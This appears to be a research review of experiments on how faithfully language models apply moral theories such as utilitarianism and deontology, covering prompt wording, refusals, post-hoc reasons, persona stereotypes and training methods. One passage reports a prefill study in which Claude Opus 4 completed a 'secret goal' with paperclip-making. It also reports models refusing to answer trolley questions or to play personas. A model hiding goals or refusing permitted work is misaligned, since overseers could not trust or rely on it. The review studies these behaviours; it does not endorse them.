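Models probably lost some points in *MoReBench* because of the rubrics, but they also make mistakes that no change in marking would remove, such as switching from strict rules to counting lives when the stakes rise. These mistakes have at least four possible causes. The wording of a case may suggest which considerations matter, training may keep the model from giving a certain verdict, the model may choose first and find reasons afterwards, or the theory's name may call up a stereotype of the people who hold it. More than one cause can affect the same answer.

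The evidence is mostly indirect, because nearly all the relevant experiments gave models no named theory to follow. They show which factors can shift a model's moral answers, but not how often these factors make a prompted model depart from its theory.

### Wording that supplies the considerations

Nokhiz and colleagues reported the 78% contradiction rate from a small experiment, in which they tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all small models, on four scenarios they wrote. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. The others are about dividing money between library branches, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing an employee who has broken the rules but is sorry.

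For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts to suggest each theory (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), making 36 in all. No prompt named its theory. Each consisted of the scenario, a sentence of moral commentary and the question "Is this morally correct?" Human annotators and software agents running on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then compared each model's three answers for each theory in pairs. Three models with three pairs each gave nine pairs per theory for each scenario, and the table shows how many conflicted.

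| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library branches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital programmes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing an employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The 78% figure is the seven out of nine in the top row. Over all four scenarios, the rate for deontology is 25%. The paper reports averages of 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics, but its figures for the individual scenarios average 19% and 8%. In the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted.

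The three prompts in each set differ in more than surface phrasing, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differing only in that. One deontological prompt about the mother says that lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another says that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Each then asks whether this is correct. Because the first question is about lying and the second is about telling the truth, a consistent person could answer no to one and yes to the other.

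Some of the utilitarian prompts contain different facts. According to one prompt about the libraries, funding small rural branches would create "a massive surge in marginal utility". According to another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. A utilitarian should take these different facts into account, and giving the same verdict both times might mean ignoring some of the consequences.

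Several of the published conflicts are also not strict contradictions. In response to separate prompts, Llama answered that the morality of lying to the mother depends on motivations and consequences, and that the morality of telling her the truth depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. The researchers counted this as a conflict because the two statements "do not completely align", but both could be true. In the library scenario, Llama called funding the rural branches "morally justifiable" and later gave a similar verdict on favouring the busy ones. Both policies can be justifiable, and the contradiction arose largely because the translation into logic turned the first statement into an obligation.

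The experiment is better evidence that small models build their answers from whatever considerations the prompt mentions. Llama discussed mercy when the commentary praised mercy towards the employee, and called professional integrity an important virtue when the commentary praised that instead. The same could easily happen with a named theory, because "You are a deontologist" doesn't specify which duties to consider, and a model may take them from the description of the case.

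Models may also depart from the theory because they are unstable and change their answers whenever the wording changes, though newer models seem steadier than that. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of scenarios that put the same facts in different words. Every model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without extra reasoning. Ten pairs is a small sample, and these models are much more capable than the ones Nokhiz and colleagues used, so the contrast doesn't prove that added considerations caused the earlier conflicts.

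A researcher could test the two explanations with the charity's choice between the library and the clinic. The model would get the same theory every time, with four versions of the case that state the same facts. Two versions would differ only in neutral wording, a third would end with a remark about the importance of promises, and the fourth with a remark about the patients. If only the remarks changed the verdict, the model would be taking its considerations from the wording. If the verdict changed just as often between the two neutral versions, or between repeated runs of the same version, the model would be unstable in general.

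### Training that blocks or hides a verdict

Developers train assistants not to endorse harming people, but act utilitarianism sometimes requires harming people. A model might therefore work out the utilitarian verdict and not give it, or its training might lead it to a different verdict.

Himmelreich's experiments on the trolley problem suggest that a model may refuse to give a verdict under one prompt but give it under another. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by a request for a yes or no and the number of deaths. When Himmelreich gave GPT-4o this prompt 100 times in March 2026, it answered yes 14 times and refused or gave no clear answer 69 times. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the problem in full, and 99 times when the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible.

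Himmelreich also used the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five people is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The table shows the percentage of yes answers, which endorse sacrificing one person to save five.

| Model and case | Original wording | Full description | "Is it morally permissible...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
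| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 71 | 53 |

The reasoning model o3-mini refused to answer the original footbridge question 86% of the time. When the prompt described the case in full, it never refused and usually answered yes, so its refusals had obscured a mostly utilitarian pattern of answers. GPT-4o, by contrast, answered no at least 97% of the time in every version of the question, so it had few refusals that a better prompt could remove.

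The results for GPT-4o-mini are harder to interpret. It answered that pushing the person was permissible but almost never that the user should do it. Those answers are compatible, but the model also answered yes to a version of the trolley question in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of yes and no, so some of its yes answers may reflect a bias toward the word yes.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals in the trolley case to the advisory question "Should I...?", but that may be only part of the cause. When a full description of the case replaced the sentence "You know the Trolley Problem", the model answered yes every time, and it was answering the same advisory question if the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The refusals may have come from asking for advice about a situation that the prompt didn't describe. They also varied over time, perhaps because OpenAI changed the safety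 filters or other software around the model. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time.

A model's firm no in the footbridge case could come from human writing rather than safety training, since many people who would divert the trolley also refuse to push someone. One way to find out is to compare versions of a model from before and after a stage of training. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested preference training this way in four open models. Preference training teaches a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. In the three larger models, it made the stated reasons slightly more deontological but also made the models more likely to save the larger of two groups. So this stage of training doesn't simply suppress utilitarian verdicts,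 at least when someone will die whatever the model chooses. It may still suppress them when the model would have to endorse an act like pushing. *MoralReason* (2025) found that a small model favoured virtue ethics before any assistant training, so some leanings predate that training.

Training can also stop a model from adopting a persona at all. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a character with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups.

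Researchers disagree about whether training removes a model's other personas or only makes them harder to reach. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that assistant training removes a model's natural ability to adapt its personality to the context. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity linked to four personality traits survived later training, although their effect on the model's answers weakened, mainly during preference training. If moral outlooks survive training in the same way, a model that refuses to answer as a utilitarian may still be able to do so.

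To test whether caution explains a model's departures from utilitarianism, a researcher could tell it to apply act utilitarianism to two cases with the same amounts of welfare at stake. In one, pushing a person off a bridge would save five others. In the other, breaking a promise to one donor would prevent five equally large losses to other people. A utilitarian has to give the same verdict in both. If the model recommends breaking the promise but not pushing the person, it can apply the theory, but something about killing prevents it from doing so. If it rejects both, it isn't applying the theory even where developers have little reason to train caution. Testing the model on both cases before and after each stage of training would then show whether the difference came from the pretraining text or the developers' later training.

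### Reasons that may not drive the choice

A model could also reach its verdict for reasons unrelated to the theory and then describe the verdict in the theory's terms. Samway and colleagues looked for signs of this by varying whether models gave their reasons before or after choosing. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and a model has to decide which of two groups to save, each with one to five people. The people differed in age, gender, fitness and social status.

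A model judge sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The researchers then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, giving a score from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). The average score was 0.05 when models reasoned before choosing (about 53% consequentialist reasons) and 0.23 when they chose first (just over 60%).

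According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontological principles. But on average the two kinds of reason were almost equally common, and the reasoning was deontological only compared with the later explanations.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models forced to choose before reasoning rely on associations from their training, such as associations with particular groups of people, and then construct a consequentialist justification. But the order also affected the choices. Models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first, on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The explanations may have differed because the models were explaining different choices. A model that saved one doctor instead of five criminals might accurately give the doctor's future contribution to society as its reason,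 and the judge would count that as consequentialist.

The categories also match the theories only loosely. The researchers class rewarding people for past contributions as consequentialist, although a consequentialist has no direct reason to care about the past. They class the principle that all lives are equally valuable as deontological, but utilitarians also count everyone equally, and models that gave this reason more often tended to save more people. Every model gave a larger share of deontological reasons when the groups were the same size, but this doesn't show that the models had switched theories, because counting lives can't settle a choice between equal groups.

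Comparing only cases where a model made the same choice in both orders would remove the main ambiguity. If its reasons still differed, the order would be affecting the model's explanation independently of its choice.

Madur found that newer models' descriptions of their reasoning also changed more often than their verdicts. The five models gave a yes-or-no verdict on 100 scenarios and labelled their approach as utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. Switching on extra reasoning changed each model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and its label in 9% to 19%. This could mean that the labels have little to do with how the models decide. But labels also varied more when a model answered the same question three times in the same mode, changing in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with at most 7 for verdicts. The models also had six labels to choose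 from but only two verdicts.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suggest that training teaches models to sound like mature moral thinkers without teaching them to reason like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. At stages 1 and 2 a person thinks about punishment and self-interest, at stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles. About half of people's responses are at stage 4.

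The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. In one condition they only asked for a response, in another they told the model to think step by step, and in a third they told it to answer as a moral philosopher. Model judges put 86% of the responses at stage 5 or 6. The average stage was 5.20 for the plain prompt, 5.48 for the step-by-step prompt and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.15).

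These results are weak evidence that models give the same high-minded answers whatever the prompt, because the philosopher prompt named no theory and Kohlberg's stages aren't moral theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian both reason from abstract principles, so a model could switch perfectly from one to the other and stay at stage 5 or 6. When Xu and Sun named theories and measured how far each answer applied them, the prompts had large effects.

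Kasat and colleagues also admit that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to write. They partly checked for this by looking at a model trained for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary.

The researchers' finding of "moral decoupling" is more relevant to fidelity. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. For most models, though, reasons and choices broadly matched. A choice also probably doesn't have a stage of its own. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, and people at any stage can defend either decision.

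A more direct test would be to change the model's decision and ask it to explain the new one. Suppose a model prompted to follow act utilitarianism correctly recommends the clinic when the clinic would do more good overall. The researcher replaces its recommendation with "build the library" and asks it to explain the decision. A model that relies on the theory should point out that the decision doesn't fit the facts. If it defends the library on utilitarian grounds with equal confidence, its explanations can't be trusted as evidence of how it decides. The researcher would also need to invite the model to correct its earlier answer, since it might otherwise defend the library only because the prompt asked it to.

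### A stock character instead of a theory

A model might also play the part of a utilitarian instead of applying utilitarianism. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws on earlier work by others to describe how this could happen. A language model learns to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters because so much of its training text is by or about people. Developers then train it further to play one character, the helpful Assistant. According to this account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

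Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it very implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal. The model apparently drew on a stock fictional AI to complete the sentence.

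The prompt "you are a utilitarian" may similarly produce a character that depends on how utilitarians appear in the training text. Utilitarian philosophers write at length about why people should usually keep promises and care for their friends, but in novels, online arguments and critics' examples, a utilitarian is more often someone who coldly sacrifices the few for the many. This explanation is an extension of the persona selection model, not a finding, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the model is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which draws on the same account, adds that many of the characters a model can play may lack a stable profile. A "utilitarian" could be one of these, with a recognisable voice but no settled views.

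Researchers have studied stereotyped characters more closely in simulations of social groups. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that is distinguishable from an ordinary response and exaggerates the features that distinguish it. On the topic of computers and electronics, GPT-4 discussed the topic when answering as "a person" but focused on issues of identity when answering as a nonbinary person. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that instructions about a persona's inner outlook, and not just demographic labels, were the main cause of polarisation in simulated social networks. An instruction to hold a moral theory also describes an inner outlook.

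Cheng and colleagues measure exaggeration by comparing three sets of responses. For the charity case, the model would first discuss the gift as an ordinary person, then speak as a utilitarian about nothing in particular, and then discuss the gift as a utilitarian. The researcher would score each set by how close its language is to typical persona language rather than typical topic language. If the three scores are *a*, *b* and *c* in that order, then

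exaggeration = (*c* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*).

With invented scores of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The utilitarian's response to the charity would then be much closer to a general speech about utilitarianism than to an ordinary discussion of the gift. High scores would be hard to interpret for moral theories. A faithful utilitarian has a reason to mention welfare in every case, so a high score could reflect either stereotyping or close attention to the theory.

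The most systematic evidence about personas and moral answers comes from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025). The researchers gave 15 models descriptions of 100 everyday characters. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the survey that Huang and colleagues used, ten times as each character. The researchers measured susceptibility, which is how much the average ratings differed between characters, and robustness, which is how consistent the ratings were when the model played the same character again.

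Every model's moral answers changed with the character it was asked to play. On the survey's scale from 0 to 5, the typical spread between characters, or susceptibility, was 0.66 points for the least susceptible model and 1.04 for the most. Models differed far more in robustness, which is how consistent their ratings were for the same character. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings typically varied by less than 0.01 points, and DeepSeek V3's by about 0.3. Almost all the variation in robustness was between developers, while susceptibility showed no clear pattern by developer.

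Costa and colleagues infer that models learn how different characters respond from the text that all developers use, and that each developer's later training determines how consistently a model plays them. This fits the persona selection model well, but the study tested only models that had completed this later training, so the inference rests on differences between them. A model can also play a character consistently but inaccurately, for example by repeating the same stereotype ten times.

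The two Claude models in the study were about as susceptible as the others. Claude 3 Haiku's insensitivity to Huang and colleagues' theory prompts may therefore have been specific to that model or those prompts.

Some evidence also counts against treating a theory as just another character. Marks and colleagues cite research that found patterns of internal activity for traits such as "evil" and produced the matching behaviour by adding these patterns to a model's activity. Xu and Sun used the same general method for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, but it didn't separate the two theories. Adding either pattern changed a model's scores for both theories in much the same way, and the two patterns sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Only 5% to 8% of each pattern, measured by its squared length, was specific to one theory. The shared part resembled the pattern for a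 request to apply some unnamed ethical framework. The patterns for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less, and each moved answers towards its own tone. So models may lack a distinct representation of a "utilitarian" character like those they seem to have for some personality traits, or the method may have failed to find one.

Unlike the patterns, the prompts separated the theories. The judge gave no credit for merely naming a theory. An answer had to apply the theory's standard to the situation and base its conclusion on it, so a label affects more than vocabulary. But an answer using a crude version of utilitarianism could also earn credit, because it too judges the case by welfare.

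It isn't clear that a richer description of the character would solve the problem. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that more complex descriptions made simulated people less distinct from one another. But *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the overall spread of personalities closer to that of real people. The studies used different measures, and neither tested moral theories.

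A good test would use cases where the stereotype of a utilitarian and the theory give different verdicts. Suppose a hospital could close a ward for ten very ill patients and use the money to make the waiting room nicer for 1,000 visitors. Each patient would lose 100 units of welfare, a total of 1,000, and each visitor would gain half a unit, a total of 500. An act utilitarian would keep the ward open because closing it would reduce total welfare, while the stereotypical utilitarian, who sacrifices the few for the many, would close it.

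The researcher would present the case with only the theory's name, with only its definition, and with both. Xu and Sun never used a definition without the name. If a model closed the ward whenever the prompt included the word "utilitarian" but kept it open when given only the definition, the name would be triggering the stereotype. If it closed the ward in all three conditions, it would more likely have misunderstood the theory or miscalculated.

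## Whether fuller instructions or training do better

If a short prompt triggers a stereotype, or leaves a model to take its duties from the wording of the case, a developer can write fuller instructions. The developer can also train the model to follow the theory, either by rewarding answers that match it or by fine-tuning on examples produced with a constitution. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but they rarely measured how faithfully the models followed the theory.

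### Longer prompts

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested four prompts on 12 open models of very different sizes. The simplest asked only for a verdict, and the second for reasons before the verdict. The third told the model to analyse each case through psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, analyse it again through care ethics, and combine the results. The fourth, called first-principles reasoning, named no theory. It told the model to break the case into fundamental truths, relate them to the value in question and draw a conclusion.

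Asking for reasons raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over asking for a verdict alone, after adjusting for the model and the dataset. A long prompt with Schwartz's values and care ethics did about as well, raising accuracy by 3.7 points, while first-principles reasoning raised it by 7.3. The researchers had chosen the care ethics prompt because it scored best of 32 pairings of values and theories in a trial with two of the models. A pairing that used deontology came within half a point of it.

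The printed first-principles prompt has a slot for the correct answer and tells the model to explain why that answer is right, but according to the paper's text, models had to work out the answer themselves. Some scored only about 54% on a choice between two options, which suggests that the text is right and that the printed prompt is one the researchers later used to produce training data.

*ProMoral-Bench* compares ten prompting methods on four stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It tests moral judgement on everyday acts, slightly edited versions of those acts, and Reddit posts in which someone asks who was at fault. It tests safety by checking whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The table shows eight of the methods, with scores rescaled so that 0 is the worst result on each test and 1 the best.

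| Prompt | Moral judgement | Safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Five worked examples with short reasons | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| An assigned role | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Analysis through stated values | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Plain instruction | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| First-principles reasoning | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Answer, criticise, revise | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
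| Five-stage thought experiment | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

In the thought experiment, the model wrote questions about the case, answered them, drafted three summaries, chose the best one and then decided. It used about ten times as much text as with the worked examples and scored much worse, although the rescaling makes the gap look larger than it was. On everyday acts, GPT-4.1 was right 95% of the time with worked examples and 90% with the thought experiment. Most of the worked examples' lead over a plain instruction came from the safety test, which has little to do with moral theory.

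First-principles reasoning was the best method in one study but no better than a plain instruction in the other. This may be because weaker models need to be told to take steps that stronger ones take anyway, but the studies also used different datasets.

Neither study compared naming a theory, such as act utilitarianism, with describing it in a paragraph, so neither shows that a fuller description doesn't help. The long prompts that did badly in *ProMoral-Bench* added steps such as summarising and self-criticism, but no further detail about utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics.

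### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Accuracy in these studies mostly means agreement with the people who labelled the cases. In one of the datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues used, the model reads an annotator's short self-description and tries to match that person's choice. In one case, a single donated organ could go to either a child or a famous scientist, and the annotator, a retired person in poor health, chose the scientist. Under the prompt with care ethics, the model also chose the scientist, but it wrote that "a utilitarian would argue for maximizing societal benefit". In another case, under the same prompt, it told a journalist to expose a corrupt politician because telling the truth is a duty whatever the personal consequences.

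Both answers counted as correct, although one gave a utilitarian reason and the other a deontological one. A model can therefore be marked correct without following the theory in its prompt. The researchers published these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The study also used the crowd-written deontology cases on which Zhou and colleagues had tested GPT-4. The 12 models' average accuracy on these cases was 59% when asked only for a verdict, 63% when also asked for reasons, 61% when prompted with care ethics, and 68% when prompted to reason from first principles, a prompt that didn't mention deontology or any other theory.

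A more faithful model can even score worse. In one *ProMoral-Bench* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the Reddit posts after analysing them through stated values. Its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.1% when "Self-Direction" replaced "Conformity" in the prompt. The Reddit users who supplied the labels may care more about fitting in than about independence. If so, a model that applied self-direction faithfully should disagree with them more often, and the lower accuracy could be a sign that it was following the prompt.

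The success of worked examples also needs careful interpretation. The researchers took them from the same datasets as the test questions, so the model learned the labellers' habits from them as well as the format. A developer who wanted a model to follow a theory faithfully would need examples whose answers were derived from that theory. Such examples might work well, but the researchers did not test them.

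The edited cases come closest to a test of structural fidelity. When the researchers made small changes to the everyday acts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.5% with an assigned role, and from 98.0% to 86.0% with the thought experiment. Long deliberation seems to have made the model less sensitive to changes that mattered, at least by the standard of common sense.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a small model on reasoning written by two much larger ones, which raised its accuracy on all three datasets they tried. They gave the larger models the correct answer and asked for an argument supporting it. This efficiently teaches the small model to sound principled, but it learns to argue for verdicts that someone else has already settled. In the published examples, the trained model argues for diverting a trolley when "preservation of life" is labeled as supporting the diversion,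 and against it when "autonomy" is labeled as opposing it.

### Rewarding the right verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In an early use of this approach for moral theories, Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained language models in simple games with separate utilitarian and deontological rewards. One such game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Games suit utilitarianism because their payoffs are numbers, so a designer can reward the players' total payoff without asking anyone to judge what a utilitarian would do.

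Ordinary dilemmas don't come with payoffs, so *MoralReason* needed another source of correct answers. Its researchers worked as follows:

1. They took 680 dilemmas with two options each, on which human annotators had disagreed.
2. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to reason through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist. Its choice became the correct answer for that theory.
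3. They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories didn't all agree, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.
4. They taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write its reasoning before its answer. It then wrote four answers to each training dilemma, and training favoured those with the highest rewards.
5. They trained a separate copy for each theory and tested it with a prompt that named no theory.

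An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

Suppose the model is being trained on utilitarianism and the correct answer is that a charity should fund a clinic. An answer that recommends the clinic because its patients would gain more than anyone else would lose earns 3 points if it uses no words from the list. An answer that recommends it because the director's brother works there earns 5 if it includes seven words from the list. The cap on vocabulary points ensures that a wrong verdict never beats a right one, as the researchers intended, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons support the verdict.

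| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Utilitarian training had a large effect. Under deontological training, the score peaked halfway through and then fell. Virtue training only lowered the virtue score. The table uses the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they were.

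Each theory's score is exp(*s*/*τ*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three theories, where *s* is the share of the theory's answers that the model matches and *τ* is a constant. A small *τ* turns modest differences in *s* into large differences in score, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96.4% of the time.

The published scores imply that *τ* is at most about 0.24. After utilitarian training, the utilitarian score was about 69 times the deontological one, so the two shares differed by *τ* × ln 69, or about 4.2*τ*, and two shares can't differ by more than 1. Before training, the virtue score was 2.8 times each of the others, so its share was higher than each of theirs by about 1.04*τ*, or at most 25 percentage points.

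The model's initial lean towards virtue ethics was therefore real on this test, but less striking than the gap between 0.586 and 0.207 suggests. The researchers think it may come from the text the model was first trained on. It could also come from the test's design. With three theories and only two options, at least two theories must choose the same option on each question. If virtue ethics was rarely the odd one out, a model that gave the majority answer would match it most often without any reasoning about character.

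The utilitarian result may also have a simple explanation. Across all 680 dilemmas, the first option was apparently the deontological answer 74.7% of the time and the utilitarian answer 58.5% of the time, a difference of 110 dilemmas. The theories can differ only in the 171 dilemmas that the researchers kept, so the utilitarian answer must be the second option in at least 110 of those, or 64%. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, a model could have matched most of the utilitarian answers by learning to pick the second option. Shuffling wouldn't remove every shortcut, because in the published examples the second option is also the more drastic one: killing a wounded soldier, shooting an abuser, assisting a suicide.

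The wounded soldier dilemma also gives reason to doubt the labels. The soldier can't fight now but soon will be able to, and Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill him. The dilemma leaves out how many people he might harm, whether anyone could capture him, and what would happen if armies stopped sparing the wounded. An act utilitarian would need to know these things, and would count the soldier's own life as much as anyone else's. The answer fits the stereotype of a utilitarian who readily kills, and a model rewarded for giving it may have learned that stereotype.

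The researchers suggest that virtue training failed because the model already favoured virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps Claude's virtue answers followed no pattern simple enough to learn from 119 examples, roughly as McDowell's argument against codes would predict. The answers may equally have been inconsistent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

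### Training from a constitution

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model on rewritten answers instead of rewarding its verdicts. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained for helpfulness but not for safety, which gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests. It drafted an answer to each request, and a much larger model repeatedly criticised and rewrote the draft according to one of four constitutions. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

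They trained three versions for each constitution. The broad version learned from many kinds of harmful requests, one narrow version learned only from requests about harassment, and the other learned only from requests about illegal acts.

One training request asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All three answers were refusals. The consequentialist answer's reason was that this would do more harm than good, the deontological answer's was that it would use the colleague merely as a means, and the virtue-ethics answer's was that it would be dishonest and unfair. The training therefore taught different reasons for the same verdict, which helps reason fidelity but gives a model little practice with cases where the theories conflict.

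To see whether the models had picked up the theories, the researchers asked them whether they would say each of 360 one-sentence statements, 100 for each of the three theories and 60 about deferring to authority. About half the statements contradicted their theory, so rejecting one of those statements counted as agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that agreed with each theory.

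| Training | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the source model) | 61 | 63 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75 | 56 | 86 |
| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60 | 94 | 96 |
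| Virtue, broad | 59 | 69 | 90 |
| Virtue, harassment only | 47 | 65 | 95 |
| Virtue, illegal acts only | 69 | 60 | 91 |

Training an AI system to refuse requests about harassment raised its agreement with deontology from 63% to 96%. The researchers take such results as support for the persona selection model, the view that training brings out a character the system has already learned to imitate.

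Part of the effect is that models agree less with rival theories. The researchers score each model by taking the change in its agreement with its own theory and subtracting the average change in the other three categories. The broad deontological model scores +20.4, all of it from lower average agreement with the other categories, because its agreement with deontology didn't change. The broad consequentialist model scores +49.1, with 21 points from greater agreement with utilitarianism and 28.1 from lower average agreement with the other categories.

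Virtue training again had little effect, but the source model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement. One of the statements is about trying to become more honest, brave and compassionate, which few utilitarians or Kantians would object to, so the high starting score isn't necessarily a second case of a model leaning towards virtue ethics.

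### What endorsing a sentence shows

Many of the statements test whether a model recognises a theory's slogan. One utilitarian statement is "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". A careful utilitarian could reject it because it has the same fault as the slogan "the greatest good for the greatest number". A consequentialist model accepted the statement and cited that slogan in its explanation.

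According to one deontological statement, certain duties "must always be upheld, regardless of the consequences". A follower of Ross would reject this, since Ross thought a much greater good could outweigh a promise. A model that had fully learned the deontological constitution might also reject it, because one passage of the constitution forbids certain acts whatever the benefits, while another allows exceptions in catastrophes.

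The researchers checked that the constitutions reflected their sources by asking Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate the unlabeled texts from 0 to 10. Both gave the consequentialist text 10 for consequentialism and the deontological text 10 for deontology. But a text can score 10 by covering all the main versions of a theory, and these texts cover several. The consequentialist text allows for total welfare, average welfare and extra weight for the worst off, as well as views on which people need only do enough good, so a model trained on it has no single version to follow.

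One-line prompts leave open whose flourishing matters. The virtue constitution makes the AI's own flourishing the goal, defined as the excellent exercise of rational assistance. Both judges rated the constitution lower as an account of Aristotle, at about 8.

The statements also resembled part of the training text. They were nothing like the requests to harass someone, but the rewritten answers to those requests spelled out the theory. One deontological answer explained that an action is right if it conforms to moral norms, whatever its outcomes. After training on hundreds of such answers, a model could agree with a similar sentence without being able to apply it to the charity's promise.

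The judge wasn't always consistent either. When asked about perfecting one's character, a consequentialist model said yes because good character leads to good outcomes, and a deontological model said yes because doing so fits with moral duty. Both answered from their own theory, but the judge counted only the deontological model as agreeing with virtue ethics.

### The missing comparison

Each of these methods could remove a different obstacle. A definition in the prompt can specify which version of a theory to follow, whereas a reward or slogan can't do so unless someone has already chosen the version. A written procedure can remind a model to count everyone affected. Training is a better candidate when a model understands the theory but has learned not to give the theory's verdict, as may happen with killing in the footbridge case. But training is harder to inspect and undo than a prompt,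 which a developer can read and delete, and a model trained to be utilitarian remains so even for users who never asked for that.

The evidence for improvement is uneven. *MoralReason* provides the best evidence that a method can change verdicts on cases where theories disagree, but it measures agreement with another model's version of each theory. Del Pinal and colleagues' constitutions produced training answers that argued in the theory's terms, and the trained models often did too when discussing the statements. None of these studies tested structural fidelity to a named theory. Only *ProMoral-Bench* systematically changed the facts of a case, and it scored answers by common sense.

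The papers also didn't compare the methods with one another. *MoralReason* didn't test the untrained model with a simple instruction to be a utilitarian, so its result doesn't show that 150 steps of training achieved more than that one sentence would have.

A fair comparison would use one model and one version of one theory. The researcher would test the model with no theory in the prompt, with only the theory's label, with a definition, and with a definition plus a procedure. They would then train a copy of the model on the theory and test it with and without the definition. They would also test an equally long prompt on an irrelevant topic to check whether length alone had any effect.

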